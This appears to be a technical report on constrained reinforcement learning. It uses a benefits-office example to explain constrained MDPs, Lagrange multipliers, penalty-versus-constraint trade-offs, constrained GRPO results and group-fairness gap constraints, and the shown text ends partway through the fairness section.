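# Fairness, explainability, accountability and human authority as constraints in reinforcement learning

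## Rewards, constraints and what a constraint can be placed on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that a designer attaches to outcomes. Engineers have used it to steer robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models, and researchers have tested it on decisions about people, such as who receives a health subsidy and who waits for trial in jail. People affected by such decisions usually expect fair treatment, reasons they can follow, somebody who answers for mistakes, and a human being who can overrule the machine.

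A designer could try to write all of that into the reward. However, *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) explains that a reward function puts every outcome on one numerical scale, so some amount of later gain will always make up for a harm now. A constraint instead defines which behaviours are allowed, and the agent maximises reward only among those.

### Return, cost and limit

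For example, a benefits office might use such an agent to handle incoming claims. The state is the information the agent has at a given moment, namely the claim file and the length of the caseworkers' queue. Its three actions are to grant the claim, refuse it, or refer it to a caseworker for a decision. Each claimant belongs to one of two groups, A or B. The agent's actions affect later states, because every referral lengthens the queue and a wrongly refused claimant may appeal.

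A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The return is the total reward that the policy collects over time, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1, usually makes later rewards count for less:

J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything that chance might do. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions C₁, …, C_K. Each attaches a number to every state and action, just as the reward does, and each has a limit dᵢ. The problem is then to

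maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, K,

where J_Cᵢ is the same discounted sum with the cost in place of the reward. The usual reference for this framework is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend costs that equal 1 when some event happens and 0 when it does not, because the limit, suitably rescaled, then reads as a rate. The office might count a 1 for each valid claim that the agent refuses and set the limit at 2% of all claims. That limit is silent about who bears the errors. If group B makes up a fifth of claimants, the agent could wrongly refuse one in ten of them, and nobody in group A, and still comply.

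### The occupancy measure

Finding the best policy is awkward if one works with its probabilities directly. The chance of refusing a claim in March depends on the queue in March, which depends on what the agent did in February, so the probabilities multiply together and the return is a tangled function of them. The standard way out is to change the unknowns. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

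ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor (1−γ) makes the entries add up to 1. An expected total over an endless stream of decisions now becomes a plain weighted sum:

J_f(π) = 1/(1−γ) × the sum over all s and a of ρ(s,a) f(s,a).

This total is the return when f is the reward and the expected cost when f is a cost. Both are linear in ρ, so doubling the time spent on a state-action pair doubles its contribution to each.

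Not every table of numbers is a possible ρ. The discounted time in a state has to equal the share that starts there plus the share that flows in from elsewhere. With β(s′) for the probability of starting in state s′, and P(s′|s,a) for the probability of moving there after action a in state s, the condition is

the sum over a of ρ(s′,a) = (1−γ) β(s′) + γ × the sum over all s and a of P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a).

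This is linear too, and any non-negative ρ that satisfies it belongs to an actual policy (*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). So the whole CMDP is a linear program, which can be solved exactly. In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) write out this program and show how to recover the policy by dividing ρ(s,a) by its total over all actions in state s. In practice, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe a state, so the table is often far too large to write down, and then the agent has to learn from samples.

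For example, suppose each claim is a separate one-step problem. Seven claims in ten are clear and three are doubtful, and the caseworkers can take two in ten. The agent does well on clear claims and badly on doubtful ones. Referring every doubtful claim would exceed the caseworkers' limit, and referring none would leave them idle. The best table has 0.2 for "doubtful, refer" and 0.1 for "doubtful, decide alone". Dividing 0.2 by 0.3, the share of claims that are doubtful, gives a policy that refers a doubtful claim with probability two thirds.

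So the agent chooses between actions at random, with set probabilities. Without constraints it never needs to. The possible tables form a solid with flat faces, and a linear objective always has a best point at a corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows, for long-run averages instead of discounted sums, that the table at such a corner has enough zeros to leave only one action per state if the policy visits every state. A cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners, where a policy may have to mix two actions. This is a little uncomfortable in a benefits office, where one person may see a caseworker while another with an identical file does not.

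The solution also depends on who applies. If the share of doubtful claims rises from three in ten to five in ten, the same policy refers a third of all claims, well over the limit. Tercan and Ozay stress that this dependence is specific to constrained problems. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting point, whereas a CMDP may need to be solved again whenever the starting distribution changes.

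### What a constraint can act on

The basic CMDP limits expected totals. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint, all of them numerical conditions on what happens as the policy runs. The differences between them matter to the people in the queue. A week counts as overfull here when more than 200 referred claims are waiting.

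A constraint on an expected total might allow two overfull weeks a year on average. It would not distinguish two overfull weeks every year from twenty in one year out of ten, because both have the same expectation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) makes the same point about money. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between a certain 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. A constraint can instead limit the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, but that average is not linear in ρ.

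A limit on each step would forbid any overfull week. In a simulation by Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, a government decides ten times whether to subsidise the health care of two people. When the average difference in their benefits was capped at 4, the policy went above 4 at some steps, but it never did when the cap applied to every step. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on a total can be turned into a limit on each step by tracking the budget that remains. If no year may ever have more than two overfull weeks, then after the second one the allowance is zero for the rest of the year, and the agent needs the running count as part of its state. Limits that must hold with certainty tend to reduce the return more than limits that need not.

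The office might instead cap the probability of a breach, say at a 5% chance that at least one week of the year is overfull. This is hard to optimise directly, so researchers limit an average instead, and the size of that limit determines whether the original cap is guaranteed. The chance of at least one overfull week cannot exceed the expected number of them, so keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 is enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its cost function along these lines and proves that the guarantee is exact without discounting and slightly loose with it. This limit can also rule out policies that meet the original cap. For example, a policy with ten overfull weeks in one year out of twenty-five has only a 4% chance of a breach, but its expected number of overfull weeks is 0.4. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*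 (2019) starts from a weaker replacement, which requires the probability that a week is safe to be 95% when averaged over all weeks. That permits an average of 2.6 overfull weeks a year, and the paper calls it necessary but not sufficient. To make it sufficient over 52 weeks, one would have to cut the permitted share of overfull weeks from 5% to about 0.1%.

Other constraints restrict the class of policies. The office could accept only policies that fit on a page as a list of ten if-then rules, or only policies that never read a claimant's group. These constraints have no cost function, and adding them usually means the problem is no longer a linear program. For example, requiring the same refusal probability in two states that differ only by group means equating two ratios of occupancies, so the unknowns are again multiplied together. Such constraints can also reduce the reward. Balakrishnan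 and colleagues compared three ways of limiting the effect of race on pre-trial detention, using data from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that several US states use. Withholding race from the policy shrank the difference in detention rates the most, but it also lost the most reward.

A constraint on the training procedure limits what the agent may do while it learns. The office might insist that the agent learn only from closed files, with no experiments on live claims. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by what they allow during training. Algorithms designed for limits on expected totals are typically guaranteed to meet the limit only once training has converged, so an office that trained one on real claimants would be breaching its own rule in the meantime. Learning from closed files avoids that harm, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the finished policy will keep to any limit.

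Finally, a constraint can fall on the organisation that runs the system. For instance, the office might be barred from deploying a new version until an outside auditor has tested it. The CMDP has no variable for the auditor. Nashed and colleagues point out that such an auditor would need the policy, the physical agent if there is one, and the software that connects the two.

### Two meanings of "binding"

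Optimisation texts, like Roy and colleagues, call a constraint binding when the best policy meets it with equality, so that relaxing it would raise the return. "Active" is the clearer term. The referral limit of two in ten is active because the agent would refer more without it. If the caseworkers could take four in ten, the agent would refer only three, and the limit would be slack. Balakrishnan and colleagues show a constraint changing from active to slack in a one-step version of their subsidy problem, where they limit the effect of gender on people's benefits. Under tight limits, the best policy's effect was close to the limit. Once the limit passed about 3.5, the effect stopped rising, because the policy was already the one that would be best with no constraint.

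Lawyers and administrators, by contrast, call a rule "binding" if somebody or something prevents violations, or if violations have consequences. This report calls such a rule an enforced constraint and from here on uses "binding" only in this sense. The opposite is an advisory constraint, which the system or its operator can breach without being stopped or sanctioned.

Whether a constraint is active is independent of whether it is enforced. An agent may be trained under a referral limit, with a multiplier (a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts) pushing the rate to exactly 20%. If the mix of claims changes after deployment and the rate rises to a third without anyone noticing, the limit was active in training but only advisory in use. A ban on refusing claims without a recorded reason could be slack, because the agent records one anyway, yet fully enforced by a shield, a separate component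 that blocks any refusal lacking a reason.

### How these limits differ from a physical one

Battery charge is easy to constrain because its unit is well defined and a meter gives everyone the same reading. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its charge runs out, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) applies the same CMDP to industrial processes. Some physical systems are too complex for their limits to be written as a formula, so a learned function has to estimate whether a state and action are acceptable. Even then, the engineers agree on what the function should estimate.

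People often disagree about how to measure fairness. Nashed and colleagues call it an essentially contested construct and consider choosing the right constraint about as hard as choosing a definition of fairness. In the one-step subsidy problem, the policy without constraints almost always subsidised men and never women. Balakrishnan and colleagues then imposed five definitions of fairness in turn, and the choice of definition affected who received subsidies. Most of the definitions led to policies that refused both groups. The one that compared the resulting benefits for men and women led to more subsidies for women than for men and reduced total reward by roughly 20%.

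A cost can also depend on the policy itself. Whether a refusal counts as unfair may depend on how the same policy treats everyone else, whereas the energy a car uses on a given stretch of road does not depend on how it would have driven elsewhere. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their costs can depend on the policy, but the standard algorithm they used assumes that costs do not. Nashed and colleagues observe that sequential decision systems usually leave protected attributes out of the state, which makes a limit on the gap between groups impossible to compute. The office may have to record each claimant's group to measure the gap, while keeping the agent from using that information.

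Sometimes nobody can write down the cost or the limit in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers both from people's preferences, so the constraint can be no better than those people's judgements.

Explainability, accountability and human authority depend even more directly on people. A list of ten rules may be clear to a caseworker but useless to a claimant. An audit record achieves little if no one has the standing to demand an answer. A referral limit can count the files sent to a caseworker, but the count is the same whether the caseworker spends an hour on a file or approves it in ten seconds.

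## Why a fixed penalty is not a constraint, and how constrained training works

Up to now the caseworkers' time has capped the number of claims that the benefits office's agent may refer. Suppose the office adopts the opposite rule and requires a caseworker to decide at least 30% of all claims. To keep the arithmetic short, all claims are alike here and none affects the next. A claim that the agent decides alone earns 1 on average. A referred claim earns 0.4, because a caseworker's time is expensive. If the agent decides a share x of the claims alone, the average reward per claim is

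J_R = x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.6x,

and the rule is x ≤ 0.7. Moving a claim from a caseworker to the agent always adds 0.6, so the best compliant policy decides exactly 70% alone and refers the other 30% at random. It earns 0.82.

### Why no penalty gives 30%

A designer might replace the limit with a fixed penalty c, subtracted from the reward whenever the agent decides alone. With c = 0.5, deciding alone still earns 0.5, more than the 0.4 for referring, so the agent never refers a claim. With c = 0.7, deciding alone earns only 0.3, so the agent refers every claim. At exactly c = 0.6, the two actions earn the same, so every policy ties for best and the penalised reward does not single out the right one.

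*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that a well-chosen penalty weight will enforce a constraint. A fixed weight turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent never needs to randomise, even when meeting the original limit requires randomising.

The same thing happens when decisions affect each other. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and in a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. The fixed-penalty version replaces the limits with a fixed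 reward for being in each region and gives a reward of 1 for being at the base. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one of them is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region for good. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

A fixed penalty can work when claims differ. If they are all alike, the best reward the office can earn rises in a straight line, with slope 0.6, with the share of claims the agent may decide alone. A penalty below 0.6 then makes the agent decide every claim alone, a penalty above 0.6 makes it refer every claim, and at exactly 0.6 every share is equally good. If claims differ, the line bends, and a range of penalties leads to the bend. For example, if deciding alone earns 1.1 on clear claims and 0.7 on doubtful ones, and three claims in ten are doubtful,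 any penalty between 0.3 and 0.7 makes the agent refer exactly the doubtful claims, which is 30%. Getting 30% is partly luck, though, because it depends on how many claims are doubtful. If doubtful claims fall to two in ten, the same penalty makes the agent refer only 20%.

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that fixed weights are also enough when the desired policy is at an extreme. This is why a very large weight can put a human's order to stop ahead of the task.

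### The Lagrangian and its value

The Lagrangian combines the penalty with the limit. It subtracts from the reward the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit, times a multiplier λ that is zero or more:

L(x, λ) = 0.4 + 0.6x − λ(x − 0.7) = 0.82 + (0.6 − λ)(x − 0.7).

For any given λ, the largest L the agent can reach by choosing x is an upper bound on the best compliant reward, because a compliant policy has x − 0.7 ≤ 0 and so loses nothing to the penalty term. With λ = 0, the agent decides everything alone and L is 1. With λ = 0.3, L is 0.91. With λ = 0.8, the agent refers everything and L is 0.96. The lowest upper bound is 0.82, at λ = 0.6, which is exactly what the best compliant policy earns. Optimisation texts call this lowest bound the dual value, and the difference between it and the best compliant reward the duality gap, which is zero in the office example.

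*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds for discounted CMDPs, provided that the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. For the office, referring everything is such a policy. The result isn't obvious, because for non-convex functions like the return, the dual value is usually only an upper bound.

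Their proof uses the occupancy measure. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policy for a strict limit and the best policy for a loose one gives the occupancy measure of an actual policy. By linearity, that policy meets the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two returns. The curve of best return against limit therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, this is enough to make the duality gap zero.

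The gap can be zero even when fixed penalties fail, because the theorem concerns the value, 0.82, and doesn't identify the policy that earns it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the best constrained policies always maximise L at the best multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. At λ = 0.6, the factor (0.6 − λ) is zero, so L is 0.82 whatever x is. The office would know what the best compliant policy earns, but not how to comply. Such ties are unavoidable whenever the constrained problem requires a randomised policy, because the penalised problem always has at least one solution that isn't randomised.

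The multiplier is still useful because it shows how much relaxing the rule slightly would raise the average reward. Letting the agent decide 71% of claims alone instead of 70% would add 0.006.

Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, with a small loss that depends on how closely the network can approximate any given policy. This loss can matter over long horizons. If the network's action probabilities are off by a total of ε in each state, the occupancy table can be off by as much as ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 can grow to 1, which is half the difference between two tables with nothing in common.

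### Adjusting the multiplier

Nobody at the office knows in advance that the right multiplier is 0.6, so the training algorithm has to search for it. In each round the agent finds the best policy for the current penalty, the algorithm measures the share x that this policy decides alone, and then it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(x − 0.7)),

where η is the step size. Let the multiplier start at 0 and take η = 0.5. A round in which the agent decides everything alone raises the multiplier by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A round in which it refers everything lowers it by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the agent decides alone whenever there is a tie, the first twelve rounds go like this:

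| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Decided alone | all | all | all | all | all | none | all | all | none | all | all | none |

In round 13 the multiplier is back at 0.30, so rounds 3 to 12 repeat forever. The agent decides every claim alone in seven of those ten rounds and none in the other three. Averaged over the ten rounds, it decides 70% of claims alone and earns 0.82, which matches the theory, but it doesn't decide 70% alone in any single round. If the office stops training after round 11 and uses the latest policy, no claimant will ever see a caseworker, but if it stops one round later, every claimant will. A smaller step makes the multiplier swing less, but the policy still jumps between deciding every claim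 alone and deciding none.

Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height under a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

Many algorithms for neural networks, such as Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO, 2019), adjust the policy and the multiplier together but change the policy faster. These methods may react late. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applied a method of this type to their two regions, the multiplier for one region passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy switched only about 8,000 rounds later because it had to relearn what to do. During that delay the multiplier kept rising, which made the breaches larger.

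Whether an average over rounds is good enough depends on the requirement. It may be enough for an energy budget, but a claimant who wants a person to look at her file gains little from the fact that caseworkers decided every case three weeks earlier.

### Getting a policy that complies

One fix is to average the policies. If the office draws one of the ten policies from the cycle at random for each claim, it refers 30% of claims, as it should. This is awkward with neural networks because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour, so the office would have to store every network.

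A second approach changes the updates so that the last policy is close to the best one, a property called last-iterate convergence. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a small term that keeps the multiplier from growing too large. With these additions, the policy changes smoothly as the multiplier moves, and the updates have a single solution to converge to.

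The solution slightly exceeds the limit, though. If the strength of the two terms is 0.1, the office's agent settles on deciding about 75% of claims alone, five points over the 70% limit. With a strength of 0.01, it is about 0.6 points over. Ding and colleagues note that training against a stricter limit can remove the violation. At a strength of 0.1, a limit of about 65% would bring the agent to 70%.

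They also analyse optimistic updates, the method behind *ReLOAD*. An ordinary update follows the current gradient, the direction in which the objective improves. An optimistic update doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, so it also responds to how the other side is changing. In the office, the gradient for x is 0.6 − λ. If the multiplier has just risen from 0.50 to 0.55, the gradient has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, and an ordinary update still pushes the agent towards deciding more claims alone. The optimistic update is 2 × 0.05 − 0.10 = 0, so x stops rising before the multiplier reaches 0.6.

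Apart from a constant, the office's Lagrangian is the product (0.6 − λ)(x − 0.7), and Moskovitz and colleagues demonstrate their method on a similar product of two unknowns. Ordinary updates spiral away from the solution, while optimistic updates spiral in to it. Both the policy and the multiplier have to use optimistic updates, because if only one does, they circle the solution without reaching it.

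Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead accept the switching and make it part of the policy. Their agent receives the multiplier as an extra part of its state and learns how to act for every value the multiplier might take. The multiplier keeps updating in operation. As long as it never hits zero, it tracks the agent's total excess over the limit so far. In the table above it never passes 0.75, which corresponds to a total excess of 1.5 rounds. After 100 rounds, the average can therefore be at most 1.5 percentage points over the limit.

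They prove that the long-run average meets every limit with probability one, and that the reward stays within a certain distance of the best achievable, which shrinks with the step size. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements. The drawback is that compliance now depends on continuing to update the multiplier, and somebody could switch the updates off. If an operator froze the multiplier at 0.40, the agent would never refer another claim.

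Other methods keep the policy within the limit directly. One is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each update stays within a "trust region", a small range of policy changes where a local estimate of the effects on reward and cost is still reliable. Within that region, CPO picks the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost under the limit. If the policy already exceeds the limit, CPO can take a step that only lowers the cost. Suppose x may move by at most 0.1 per update. Starting from 0.5, the agent moves to 0.6, then to 0.7, and stays there. The estimate is exact in the office example, but in larger problems it comes from samples and an update can overshoot.

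Projection takes an ordinary step towards more reward, say from 0.7 to 0.8, and then moves the result to the nearest allowed point, which is 0.7 again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend this when the allowed set has a convenient shape, because a policy that starts inside it never leaves. They also suggest writing the model in a form that cannot violate the limit. For example, the office could define x as 0.7 times a number between 0 and 1, and let the agent learn only that number. A limit on yearly totals is harder to handle this way, since nobody knows exactly which policies it allows until they know how the queue responds.

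### When no policy complies

All of this assumes that the office can satisfy its own rule. Suppose caseworkers can take only 20% of claims and any further referrals return to the agent. Then x is at least 0.8, while the rule requires 0.7 or less. Every round exceeds the limit by at least 0.1, so the multiplier rises by at least 0.05. Once the multiplier passes 0.6, the agent refers as many claims as it can, and the multiplier then keeps rising by 0.05 a round without changing the agent's behavior. No multiplier is best, because a larger one always lowers the upper bound further.

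Ramirez and colleagues note that if the multiplier never stops growing, this is a useful warning that no policy can satisfy the constraint. Ding and colleagues give a way to judge when the multiplier is too large. If the office knows of one policy that meets the limit with room to spare, the best multiplier is at most the best compliant return minus that policy's return, divided by the room to spare. Referring everything earns 0.4 and leaves room of 0.7, so the bound is (0.82 − 0.4)/0.7 = 0.6. The multiplier may overshoot this bound during training, as it did in round 6, but if it reaches 5, the policy the office was counting on probably isn't available.

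The conflict is harder to notice if the office treats the caseworkers' capacity as a second constraint with its own multiplier. With equal step sizes, the agent ends up deciding every claim alone in three rounds out of four and referring every claim in the fourth. On average it refers 25% of claims, which is five percentage points below the referral rule's minimum and five above the caseworkers' capacity. Both multipliers keep rising. Doubling the step size for the referral rule raises the average to about 27%. The step sizes therefore determine which rule is broken more, and by how much, without anyone having chosen that outcome. Fixed penalties would also produce some compromise, but the office would have no rising multiplier to alert it to the conflict.

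### When the environment is uncertain

The zero-gap theorem also assumes that the environment has one set of probabilities, even if the agent has to learn them. A cautious office might want its limits to hold across a range of plausible conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap can then be positive.

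In the paper's example, the agent earns 1 for each step in a home state but must also spend some time in a second state. One action keeps it at home, and the other takes it to the second state with a probability anywhere from 25% to 75%. From there it always returns home. The worst case for the reward is 75%, because the agent then leaves home most often, while the worst case for the required time away is 25%. No single occupancy table describes both cases, so the averaging argument fails.

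With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted time away of 0.1, their formulas give a best achievable return of 1.727 and a dual value of 1.755. (The paper's own illustration requires a discounted time of 1, which no policy in the example can reach.) Searching for the best multiplier would therefore yield a value higher than the return of any compliant policy. Ma and colleagues add that a positive gap between the dual value and the best achievable return doesn't rule out multiplier-based algorithms finding the best policy.

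Ma and colleagues propose to do without multipliers. Their method builds on an earlier one, CRPO, in which the agent reduces any breach of a limit and, when there is none, improves its reward. Near a limit, the agent can switch back and forth between the two, so the new method also stores the best policy so far that met the limits within a small tolerance. They compared the methods on a small grid where moves always succeeded during training but could slip during testing. CRPO led the agent along the shortest path, which risked breaching the limit once moves could slip, while the new method led it along a longer, safer path. The guarantee is weaker than they first claimed, because discussion during peer review revealed a mistake in the proof and they had to add an error term that grows with the amount of uncertainty.

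### The case for constraints and the case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue, partly on mathematical grounds, that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements throughout deep learning. Outside reinforcement learning, there is often no equivalent of mixing two policies, so the trade-off curve can bend inward. In their one-dimensional example, every penalty pushes the solution to one end of the range, and even where solutions tie, the right answer is not among them. Ordinary multiplier updates also fail on this example. They converged on the right answer only with damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one.

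Penalties can also take many training runs to tune. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an experiment that required removing half of a neural network's parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method needs only one. In another experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same twenty numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, fifteen did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the classifier trained with the penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a penalty that worked. Adjusting the multiplier made each training run about 5% slower in the classifier experiment and less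 than 2% slower in the parameter-removal experiment.

For fairness and human control, the most important reason to use a constraint instead of a fixed penalty is honesty. An outsider can check "at least 30% referred", and weakening it to 20% is a visible decision. Changing a penalty from 0.62 to 0.58 looks like routine tuning, but in the office example it is the difference between referring everything and referring nothing.

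Penalties also have advantages, many of which Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. They need no special software and often work well enough, while constrained methods may oscillate or add settings to tune. Penalties are also the better choice for something that is merely undesirable, where a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable would be artificial. In the office's figures, for example, the 0.4 reward for a referred claim includes a fixed penalty for the cost of the caseworker's time. The office has no reason to replace this penalty with a limit, because it knows the price of an hour and is willing to pay it.

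If the 30% rule comes from a statute, it should be a constraint. If a manager picked it because it sounded reasonable, she should probably look at the multiplier and the 0.18 per claim lost by following the rule before treating it as fixed.

A model trained with either approach can satisfy a limit on its training data but break it on new cases, and even a test on fresh data only estimates the true rate.

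### Constrained training of language and driving models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to give answers that people would rate highly. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which maximises a reward subject to limits on safety-related costs instead of merging the two into one score. Many developers have since turned to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so it does not need a separate network to predict rewards.

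*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to this method. It uses the 0-or-1 costs that Roy and colleagues recommend, so each limit is a permitted rate of violations. Each limit has an adjustable multiplier. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1, so a multiplier cannot grow without bound. If a limit cannot be met, the weight on the reward shrinks towards zero instead.

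The main finding is that the order of combining and standardising matters. The obvious approach, which combines the reward and costs using the current multipliers and then standardises the total within the group, gives more influence to terms that vary more. Suppose one answer in a group of eight breaks a rule, so the standard deviation of that cost is about 0.33. If the reward's standard deviation in the same group is 3.3, the reward has ten times the influence of the cost even though their weights are equal. Raising the multiplier for one limit also changes the scale of the total, which changes the influence of all the other limits.

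Girgis and colleagues saw the consequences when they trained a model to drive. The multiplier for staying on the road was close to its maximum, yet the model still missed the target and for a while kept making faster progress along its route. They therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly, but the multipliers have the intended effect. Separate standardisation can't help when every answer in a group breaks the rule, because the answers don't differ on that cost and so the model can't learn about it from them.

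They tested the method on school mathematics problems, using small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main reward was for short answers, and the limits covered correctness and format. With the largest model, a competing version of GRPO for several rewards got 76.8% of answers correct, with an average length of about 127 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Constrained GRPO got 88.7% correct, with answers twice as long. PPO-Lagrangian, an older multiplier-based method, reached 89.1% with somewhat longer answers, but it needs the extra network. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that correctness still matters above the threshold. They used the limit to stop the model from shortening its answers by making more mistakes.

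In the driving experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model planned routes through recorded traffic scenes. Each of three rules had a compliance target of 99%. The results below are for a set of difficult test scenes. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On the road | Right direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
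| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.490 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |

Both fixed-weight versions in the table, which also standardise each part separately, made the model drive worse than before. They made more progress along the route by leaving the road more often. Constrained GRPO had the best overall score in the table, although PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better on a set of synthetic scenes. But Constrained GRPO missed all three of its targets, and the car still left the road in about 7% of the recorded scenes. On the synthetic scenes, its compliance fell to between 83% and 90%. Those scenes were harder than the ones it trained on, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the training method and how much from the change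 of scenes.

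## Fairness as a limit on the gap between groups

Neither the 2% limit on wrongly refused claims nor the 30% referral rule distinguishes between groups A and B, so the benefits office's agent could keep to both and still treat group B much worse. The office could limit the difference directly. Let u(s,a) be what a decision is worth to the claimant, for example 1 if the office pays the claim and 0 if it doesn't. This is a different quantity from the reward R(s,a), which measures what the office wants. If J_A(π) and J_B(π) are the averages of u for the two groups, the group gap constraint is

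|J_A(π) − J_B(π)| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.05, the office could pay 60% of claims from group A and 55% from group B, but not 60% and 50%.

### From one gap to two linear limits

The absolute value isn't linear, but the constraint holds exactly when J_A − J_B ≤ ε and J_B − J_A ≤ ε. Both are ordinary CMDP limits as long as J_A and J_B are linear in the occupancy measure ρ. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, show that they are if nobody changes group. Let p_A be the share of claimants who start in group A. Then

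J_A(π) = 1/p_A × the sum over actions a and over states s in group A of ρ(s,a) u(s,a),

and the same goes for B. (Leaving out the factor 1/(1−γ) keeps J_A on the same scale as u.) The agent can't affect p_A, so it is just a constant.

If group B makes up a fifth of claimants, the cost function for J_A − J_B ≤ ε is u/0.8 = 1.25u in group A's states and −u/0.2 = −5u in group B's. Paying one claim from B therefore offsets paying four from A. Because the constraint applies only to the totals, the office never has to decide whether a single refusal is unfair.

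A limit of zero may require the agent to randomise, or may be impossible to meet. In an example by Wen and colleagues, the majority's average outcome is 0.5 under every policy, while the minority gets either 0 or 1 depending on a single choice, so the agent can close the gap only by choosing between the two options with equal probability. If both options gave the minority 0, no policy could meet the limit. But when the outcome depends only on the action, some policy always meets it, because the office can pay every claim with the same probability, even if that probability is zero.

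### When the outcome is a rate

The office may care more about a rate, such as the share of each group's valid claims that the agent wrongly refuses (the false negative rate). For group A, this rate is N_A/V_A, where N_A is the frequency of wrong refusals and V_A is the frequency of valid claims. Both frequencies are linear in ρ, but their ratio usually isn't.

If the agent's decisions don't affect how many valid claims arrive, V_A is a constant and nothing changes. Wen and colleagues stay within this easy case when they limit the gap among people who were qualified at the start, since the policy has no influence on the starting population. But people whom the office wrongly refuses may appeal, apply again or give up, and then V_A depends on the policy. Multiplying out the limit on the difference between the rates gives

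N_A V_B − N_B V_A ≤ ε V_A V_B,

which multiplies the unknowns together.

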